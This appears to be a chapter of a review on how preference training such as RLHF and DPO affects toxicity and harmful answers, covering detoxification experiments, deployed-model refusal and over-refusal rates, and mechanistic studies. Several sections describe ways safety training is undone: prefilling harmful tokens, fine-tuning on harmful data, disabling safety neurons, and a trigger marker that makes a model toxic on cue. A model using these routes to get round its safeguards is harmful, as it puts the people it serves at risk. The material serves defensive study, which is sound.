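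The InstructGPT results suggest that RLHF made toxicity easier to control by instruction. Later papers often cite them as evidence that RLHF does little about toxicity, which is a broader conclusion than they support. A developer can reduce toxicity somewhat by starting every conversation with an instruction to be respectful, but a user who can add instructions may be able to reverse this.

### General preference data

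InstructGPT's comparisons were mostly about helpfulness, so a dataset that also covers harm might reduce harmful output more. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, using about 100,000 comparisons from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They trained Meta's Llama-7B and three models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO.

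The researchers tested every training stage on about 1,200 openings that tend to provoke toxic text and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. The models wrote five continuations of each opening, and the researchers averaged the worst toxicity score for each opening to get the expected maximum toxicity. They ran both sets twice, using the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to request moral behavior the first time and rude and toxic language the second. In all four settings, the overall change was negligible and often within the margin of error. Toxicity tended to rise slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fall slightly after PPO or DPO.

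To find out why, Li and colleagues ran Perspective on the training data:

| Replies in the training data | Average toxicity score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.13 | 5.7% |
| Rejected | 0.18 | 8.6% |

The rejected replies were more toxic, so PPO and DPO trained the models to be less toxic. But the models had already learned to imitate the preferred replies, including thousands of toxic ones, and the second stage did little more than reverse the resulting increase in toxicity. Few of the comparisons concerned toxic wording. At most 14.3% of pairs contained a highly toxic reply (fewer if some pairs contained two), and the rest would have taught the models about other things.

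This explanation fits the way Anthropic collected the data, since the "better" reply was sometimes only the less bad of two. It also explains why supervised fine-tuning lowered toxicity for InstructGPT but not for Li and colleagues' models. InstructGPT learned from example answers written by contractors, while Li and colleagues' models imitated replies written by another model. The researchers estimated how much each training example contributed to their models' behavior. They did not test the explanation by retraining without the toxic replies, which would have taken a lot of compute.

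The training changed other behavior a great deal, so weak training does not explain the flat toxicity results. The models agreed with fewer than 40% of a set of stereotyped statements about demographic groups before training and more than 80% afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons about helpfulness taught the models to agree with users. The models also got better at identifying bad behavior without producing less toxic text. On a test of moral judgement, the share of wrong actions they failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

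### Pairs built to reduce toxicity

In three later experiments, researchers used DPO on pairs they built to contrast toxic answers with acceptable ones. Software labeled the preferences in all three.

In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to judge replies. A smaller Llama 2 model wrote two replies to each dialogue, and the researchers kept a pair only if the judge accepted exactly one reply. They trained one model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

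For their own method, they added a third reply that was deliberately toxic. During supervised fine-tuning, they showed the model about 8,000 dialogues that ended in an unsafe reply, each with a special marker. Adding the marker to a new dialogue then made the model write a toxic reply. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + \gamma\,[\Delta_{\text{tox}}(y_w) - \Delta_{\text{tox}}(y_t)]\big)$$

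where $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y_t$ are the chosen, rejected and toxic replies. The first bracket is the same as in ordinary DPO. In the second, $\Delta_{\text{tox}}(y)$ is the log-probability of a reply under the model in training minus its log-probability under a frozen copy that sees the marker. The loss falls as the model becomes less likely than that copy to write the toxic reply. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much this counts.

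In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used Google's Gemma-3-1B, which had no earlier safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments, and the researchers paired the least toxic reply to each comment with the most toxic. In one run, a text classifier scored the replies. In two others, the scores came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers chose toxicity as a simple first test, but their longer-term interest is in faults such as dishonesty, which may be hard to detect from text alone.

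In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had chat models build their own pairs in four steps:

1. The model writes freely, then lists the toxic expressions in its own output. The 50 most frequent become its list of warning signs.
2. As the model continues new prompts, a program checks each word against the list.
3. If a word matches, the model judges whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it.
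4. The rewritten sentence becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

The table gives the share of toxic outputs before and after DPO. Each study used its own prompts and its own measure of toxicity, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

| Study and model | What made the labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee, ordinary DPO | Llama 2 chat model | 4.7% | 0.1% |
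| Kim and Lee, adversarial DPO | The same, plus replies written to be toxic | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Wehner and Fritz | Text classifier | 23% | 11% |
| Wehner and Fritz | One probe | 23% | 14% |
| Wehner and Fritz | Ten probes | 23% | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | The model itself | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | The model itself | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | The model itself | 33.7% | 8.0% |
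| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | The model itself | 37.1% | 13.7% |

Adversarial DPO reduced toxicity about elevenfold, from 13.3% to 1.2%, but ordinary DPO ended with a lower rate. The starting rate for adversarial DPO was unusually high because training on the unsafe dialogues had made the model more toxic even without the marker. The model trained without them started at 4.7%. The 1.2% figure comes from the paper's table, although its text describes all the final toxicity rates as below 1%.

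The results for Gemma are less certain. Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and tested it on only 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four answers and could easily be chance. The classifier that judged the final outputs had also labeled the training pairs in the best run, which favors that run, and the probes had learned from its labels too.

Zhang and colleagues used Perspective to measure the toxicity of continuations of text from ToxiGen. Perspective is poorly suited to this, because Hartmann and colleagues found that it misses most of ToxiGen's hateful sentences. The models may have learned to avoid the toxicity that Perspective detects but kept some of the politely worded prejudice that it misses. Every model also still produced at least one severely toxic output, with a score above 0.90.

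Even so, the self-made pairs worked better than two existing datasets. Qwen's toxic share fell only to 33.6% after training on ParaDetox, a dataset of human rewrites, and to 30.7% after training on ChatGPT-generated pairs. This may be because the self-made pairs contain the model's own mistakes. Their rewritten answers were also rarely toxic, with at most 0.02% scoring above 0.5, compared with 5.7% of the preferred replies in Anthropic's data.

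### What the detoxified models lost

Kim and Lee's models became more evasive, meaning that they more often avoided a subject with replies such as "I don't know". GPT-4 judged this on 772 dialogues in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and on ordinary conversations:

| Model | Toxic replies when provoked | Evasive replies when provoked | Evasive replies in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
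| Supervised, no unsafe dialogues | 4.7% | 35.1% | 9.4% |
| The same after ordinary DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 23.7% |
| Supervised, with unsafe dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| The same after ordinary DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| The same after adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 2.7% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both models started from the same weights. In the 772 provocative dialogues, the model trained with adversarial DPO gave about eight more toxic replies and about 59 fewer evasive ones than the model trained with ordinary DPO. Which method is better depends on the product, since ordinary DPO's extra evasion might be acceptable in a children's tutor but would not be in many general assistants.

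Kim and Lee argue that evasive replies are a safe choice for a model when the difference between chosen and rejected replies is vague. An explicitly toxic reply shows the model more clearly what to avoid. The judge, a Llama 2 chat model, may also have contributed by favoring cautious replies. Meta had found that adding safety data to Llama 2's training increased false refusals.

All of these figures depend on GPT-4's verdicts. Kim and Lee compared the verdicts with human labels on 300 replies and found an F1 score of 0.776, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their training method teaches a model to be toxic on cue, and they warn that someone could exploit this or trigger it by accident.

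The other two studies checked general ability and found little damage. Gemma predicted Wikipedia text about equally well after each kind of DPO. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. After training, accuracy went from 47.5% to 47.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.5% to 63.2% for Qwen. Neither test measures whether a model has become evasive in conversation.

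Wehner and Fritz found that toxicity was harder to detect from the model's internal activity after training with the text classifier's labels. New probes ranked a toxic answer above a harmless one 77% of the time, compared with 93% after training with one probe's labels. These estimates are rough because few of the detoxified models' answers were toxic. The difference matters mainly to developers who want to use probes to monitor a model after training.

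### Harmful requests

Preference training can also reduce help with harmful requests when the labels cover safety directly, as the Safe RLHF results of Dai and colleagues show. For deployed models, the main source of evidence is the system card, a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes at release. Anthropic reports the share of harmful requests to which its models respond harmlessly. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the harmful-response rate:

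| Model | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% |

The first harmful-response rate comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which gives 2.73% for the earlier Opus 4. The Opus 4.5 figures and the Opus 4.1 over-refusal rate come from a LessWrong commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The last two rows come from *Section 8*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card.

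Over-refusal is now rare on these tests. Opus 4.6 refused about one harmless request in 140, and Mythos Preview about one in 1,700. But Mythos Preview also gave harmful answers about three times as often as Opus 4.6. Almost all of that difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a new category in the test. Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of these, and Opus 4.6 fewer than 5%. The category must make up about 7% of the test or less, because that gap raised the overall rate by only 1.4 percentage points. A test with more questions about drugs would have given a much higher overall rate. Because the average depends so heavily on the mix of requests, the table does not show a reliable trend from Opus 4.1 onwards.

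More recent cards show similar results. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports high harmless-response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model rarely over-refused but had a slightly lower harmless-response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances.

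The balance between caution and usefulness is less settled in computer security, where the same task can help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often.

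OpenAI reported that its human reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers about illegal activity safe. The remaining 10% cannot be compared with Anthropic's rates because the reviewers applied their own ideas of safety to a different set of prompts. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

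### What the deployed rates leave out

None of these rates isolates the effect of preference training, because developers of deployed models combine it with other methods, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, written instructions and separate filters. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. The weights were the same, so training cannot explain the difference.

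Classifiers outside the model can also block requests. Anthropic writes that those around Claude Fable 5.1, another of its models, would continue to block some harmless or borderline requests as a precaution. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests. When a harmless request fails, a classifier may therefore have blocked it, even if the model itself almost never over-refuses.

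Measuring the effect of safety training would require comparing the model with the same model before that training, under the same instructions and without filters. Anthropic has made something close to this, a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which it used to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Giving both versions the same harmful requests would show the combined effect of the extra safety training. Isolating the effect of preference training would require another version with all the same training except the preference comparisons.

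Most of the rates also come from single requests, but people who want harmful help can keep trying. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might respond well at first, then give harmful information after the user has rephrased the request several times. Results in longer conversations can also vary by subject. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

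## What training changes inside the model, and how easily it is undone

After training, a model may rarely give harmful answers because it has lost the ability to write toxic text, or because it still has the ability but rarely uses it. The difference matters to anyone who trains the model further or releases its weights, because a model that still has the ability can start producing toxic text again. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that DPO mostly leaves the ability in place.

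### Toxic components in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic words in GPT-2 medium, a small model with no safety training. GPT-2 medium represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes it through 24 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. Part of every layer consists of 4,096 neurons. If $x$ is the incoming vector, neuron $i$ adds

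$$g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero. Each value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely.

The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 labeled online comments to find the neurons that favor toxic words. The probe classified 94% of new comments correctly, and they used its weights as the direction for toxicity in the model's internal space. They picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The words these vectors promoted most included swear words, sexual terms and insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one of the vectors in the final layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

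Next, the team trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 steered toward toxic text with the probe. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

Yet the toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.99, as it was for all the model's other weights. The difference was in the vectors that reached the toxic neurons. Here is an invented case with two numbers in place of 1,024:

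| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector $x$ | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| Key vector $k$ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| $x \cdot k$ | 2 | −0.5 |
| Activation $g(x \cdot k)$ | 1.95 | −0.15 |

The neuron is the same after training, but it adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues traced the shift in the incoming vector to tiny changes in many neurons of earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction from the shift. They could still produce it because most neurons are inactive at any given moment and have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of whatever they add. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains why the changes are small and widely spread.

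If training had only bypassed the toxic neurons, it should be possible to reactivate them. The team confirmed this by changing a few weights in the trained model. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before training, and fluency did not suffer.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree with the first study that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic neurons intact, but they disagree about how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from bypassing those neurons. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, also worked on this one.

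The team trained GPT-2 medium and three larger base models on the same training pairs, then tested the earlier explanation with activation patching. In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, this change alone should have lowered toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
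|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

These scores come from Detoxify, so they are not comparable with the Perspective scores in the first study. Choosing toxic neurons by the words they promote instead of by the probe gave even smaller shares.

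Yang and colleagues found that the rest of the effect was spread over the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed the model less toward toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The first group includes neurons whose value vectors point away from toxicity, which the earlier account had left out. DPO made these neurons more active and made neurons that point toward toxicity less active.

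Patching every neuron in the first set reproduced about 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama, 94% in Gemma and more than 100% in the other two models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had selected exactly the neurons whose push toward toxicity had fallen. A second experiment avoided this problem by using nothing from the DPO-trained models. The team changed the activations of 55% of neurons in the original models by about 1%, raising or lowering each one depending on the direction of its value vector. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, although their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

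The later study has better evidence on this point because it measured the toxic neurons' contribution directly, and in four models instead of one. However, patching with averages could miss an effect that occurs only when a swear word is likely. The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed toward toxicity on one and away from it on another.

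The two accounts have different practical implications. If a few toxic neurons were responsible, a developer might be able to find and delete them. If the effect depends on thousands of small shifts, there is no small set of neurons to delete, and Yang and colleagues warn that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could bring the toxicity back.

### Shallow alignment

Unlike GPT-2, chat models learn to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that these models' safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow alignment, where depth means position in the answer, not the layers of the network.

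"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports tests of chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Similar openings also worked on the base models, which had no safety training. When answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of requests that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. The training text of base models contains many refusals, and text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making these opening words more likely.

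To check whether the chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had another model write a harmful answer to each request. They then compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model and its base model at every position $k$ in that answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of starting with a particular refusal word and the chat model has a 99% chance. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 2.9. If, ten tokens later, the two models give the most likely next word probabilities of 65% and 60%, the divergence there is about 0.005. In the real models, divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

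The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can make the complete answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of the opening. The model then remains likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When an answer already contained the beginning of a harmful reply, the chat models continued with harmful content more than half the time.

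Standard training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that already refuses at the start of its response rarely writes a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalize.

### What deeper training improved

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In half the cases, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to stop partway and refuse. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to keep giving its original answers to ordinary requests. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, not preference comparisons.

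After this training, the divergence from the base model was much higher at later positions. The share of harmful answers fell in every test:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for drawing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

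The model lost little general quality. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, but this comparison doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. The smaller improvement against adversarial text suggests that shallow alignment is only part of the problem. The experiment started from a finished chat model because Meta has not published everything needed to repeat its safety training from the beginning.

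### How later fine-tuning affects safety

Developers' own tuning usually makes a model less toxic. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares two Llama and two Gemma base models with the instruction-tuned versions that Meta and Google released. The share of outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell in all four. The Gemma models were less toxic than the Llama models both before and after tuning, and the tuned Gemma-2-2B produced very little toxic text even for highly adversarial prompts. The same comparison was not possible for the Phi models in the study because Microsoft had not released their base versions. Like the rates for deployed models, these results don't isolate the effect of preference training.

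Companies often fine-tune such a model again for their own purposes, and this can weaken its safety training even when their data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues trained their two chat models on three ordinary datasets and then repeated the 330 harmful requests. They also tried a modified training loss that limits changes to the first five tokens of an answer. These are the harmful-response rates:

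| Later training data | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, modified loss | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 to summarize conversations made it about 15 times as likely to give a harmful answer, while Gemma hardly changed. Developers therefore can't tell how much damage fine-tuning will do from how harmless the data looks, and have to repeat the safety tests after each round. These figures measure help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning may affect toxic wording differently.

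The modified loss works by weakening the training signal for a token once the model has become more likely to produce it. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1. The modified version multiplies the signal at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the chat model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The weight starts at 1. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.04 at the second position but 0.90 at the twentieth. Early tokens therefore stay close to the chat model's, while the rest of the answer can still adapt to the new task.

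The modified loss reduced performance on the new tasks only slightly, except that Llama-2's mathematics accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. When the data was designed to undo safety training, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful-response rate to between 80% and 91%, compared with 2% to 11% under the modified loss.

But this protection works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can require it. Someone who holds the weights can use any loss function and can deliberately reverse safety training, often at little cost. Qi and colleagues found that their deeper training made Llama-2 more durable under harmless fine-tuning but still left it vulnerable to deliberately harmful data.

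### Representation-erasure preference optimization

One possible repair is to remove the internal differences that allow a model to write toxic text. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) try this with a method called REPO in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Like DPO, REPO uses pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of the same prompt, but it trains on the model's internal vectors instead of the probabilities of its answers.

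REPO adds a small classifier that reads the vector for each token in the final layer and estimates the probability $q$ that the token came from the toxic text. With $d = 1$ for toxic text and $d = 0$ for harmless text, the classifier's loss at each token is

$$-\big[d \log q + (1-d)\log(1-q)\big]$$

Training adjusts the classifier to lower this loss and the language model to raise it. If the classifier gives a toxic token a $q$ of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If the vectors for toxic and harmless text become indistinguishable, the classifier can do no better than $q = 0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.69.

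On its own, this could ruin the model, since vectors that are all identical are also indistinguishable. REPO therefore adds a KL term that keeps the next-token probabilities on harmless text close to those of the original model. The language model's full objective is

$$\text{minimise} \quad \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the KL term, $L_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's average loss and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The final layer's vectors determine the next-token probabilities. If a toxic passage produces the same vectors as a harmless one, the model has no basis for continuing it in a more toxic way.

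The team trained GPT-2 and the Gemma-2B base model on Lee and colleagues' pairs, then tried to bring the toxicity back. These are average Perspective scores on the 1,199 provocative prompts:

| | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
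| After further training on harmless text | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| After further training on toxic text | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| With adversarial prompts | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| After edits to internal activity | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO had the lower score in every test, with the largest gap on adversarial prompts. The researchers measured MMLU accuracy only for Gemma, where it was 42.2% with REPO and 41.8% for the original model.

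The results do not show that REPO erased the ability to write toxic text. Further training on a few toxic examples undid about 29% of REPO's improvement in GPT-2, compared with 46% of DPO's. Edits to GPT-2's internal activity raised toxicity slightly more after REPO than after DPO, and the REPO model remained less toxic only because it had started lower. One comparison for Gemma is also doubtful because, on both of the study's test sets, DPO's results are identical after harmless and toxic training, which may be a copying error.

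REPO seems to work better when it applies its classifier to each token. In this standard version, the largest changes occurred at toxic words and in the later layers. When the researchers first averaged the vectors over short stretches of text, the changes spread to harmless words and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse. REPO also altered the weights more than DPO did, which may help explain its durability, since earlier research linked larger weight changes to greater resistance to retraining.

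All of this evidence comes from small base models. The researchers did not test chat models or measure whether models help with harmful requests. They scored toxicity only with Perspective, and nobody rated the outputs by hand. They argue that REPO should work on larger models because it needs only access to internal vectors, but they have not shown that it does.

### Addition by Subtraction

The second repair strengthens refusals instead of trying to remove harmful abilities. Earlier studies had found that refusals in chat models can depend on a small share of neurons, so that disabling 1–5% of them removes much of the safety training and leaves general ability almost intact. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, train models to refuse without relying on those neurons:

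1. They identify the neurons on which refusals depend most and rank them by importance. These neurons' weights stay fixed throughout training.
2. They switch off the most important fifth and train the rest of the model with DPO, using refusals or other safe answers as the preferred responses.
3. Every 200 training steps, they switch off the next fifth, until the model has to refuse without any of the original safety neurons.
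4. They switch all the neurons back on. The model then has its old safety mechanism as well as whatever it learned to use in its place.

Training used 1,000 safety comparisons and up to 1,000 harmless prompts, some of which merely sounded dangerous. The researchers tested four chat models. The table's two harm-score columns show how specific and convincing the models' harmful answers were after two attacks on their internal workings, from 0 (none) to 1 (most harmful). The next column gives the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled when the wording was meant to disguise or justify them. Each cell shows results before and after the repair.

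| Model | Harm score, safety neurons disabled | Harm score, refusal signal suppressed | Disguised requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

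The models improved on disguised requests even though the training data contained none. A more persistent attack that disabled three times as many neurons raised the scores in the first column to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the original models.

The extra DPO training alone accounts for about 40% of the gradual method's improvement. Which neurons are switched off, and when, accounts for the rest. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma the same training without switching anything off, its score in the first column fell from 0.71 to 0.52. The score was 0.50 with random neurons switched off, 0.38 with all the safety neurons switched off at once, and 0.23 with the gradual method.

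General ability changed little, with MMLU scores shifting by −3.2 to +0.7 percentage points, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose by 9 to 14 points. The over-refusal figures are less informative because they come from only 100 prompts, so Gemma's increase amounts to two extra refusals. These prompts also come from the same collection as some of the training prompts, so a model could do well on them and still refuse other kinds of harmless request.

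Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attacks that fine-tune the model on harmful data, and they did not test later fine-tuning on harmless data. Their results therefore don't show whether the repair would have prevented the damage that Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2. They also inferred how widely the new safety mechanism is spread through the network from the failure of attacks on a few neurons, and did not measure it directly. They tested whether the model helps with harmful requests, not whether its wording is toxic, so their results cannot be compared with REPO's.

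## What feedback costs, and when AI judgements replace human ones

A person's judgement of which of two answers is better costs between ten cents and several dollars. A language model can make the same judgement for between a tenth of a cent and six cents. Price is one reason developers use AI feedback in place of human labels. Another is that the people who compare harmful answers have to read them, and some say the work has damaged their mental health.

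### The parts of a price

The price of a human comparison starts with the judge's time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report that their annotators needed between 10 seconds and 5 minutes for each pair. A developer may also want several people to judge the same pair, has to recruit, train and supervise them, and throws some of their work away. With $k$ judges per pair, $m$ minutes per judgement, an hourly wage of $w$, a multiplier $h$ for management and a share $q$ of comparisons that pass quality checks,

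$$\text{price per usable comparison} = \frac{k \, h \, w \, m}{60 \, q}$$

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people who rate Google's AI answers for the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour. At that wage, a three-minute comparison costs $0.80. If management adds 50% and the developer discards a fifth of the comparisons, each usable comparison costs $1.50 with one judge and $4.50 with three.

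Management can add far more than half to the cost of labellers' wages. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling work in Kenya, while the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama told TIME that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

### Published prices

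Few developers publish what they pay, and the available figures include different things.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used the list price of Google Cloud's labelling service in 2023, about $0.11 for every 50 words. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67. For an AI label they assumed GPT-4's prices at the time. The model would read 830 tokens and write 61, and it would do so twice, with the summaries in either order:

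$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The human figure leaves out training and any premium for experts, and the AI figure leaves out the work of setting up the system. The researchers did not pay the AI price, because they used Google's own PaLM 2 models as judges.

Liu and colleagues put their annotation cost at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months. Their annotation was cheaper than most partly because they prioritized pairs with a clear right answer, had language models check many answers beforehand and discarded pairs they could not decide. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay.

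The highest of these figures, $1.30 per sample, comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). It is based on the red-teaming work of Ganguli and colleagues, for which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. That comes to about $1.55 for each of the roughly 39,000 attacks in the paper, or about $1.33 for each of the 45,000 in the public dataset. Each sample is a whole conversation that a worker planned and wrote, often choosing between replies several times, so $1.30 is not the price of a single judgement.

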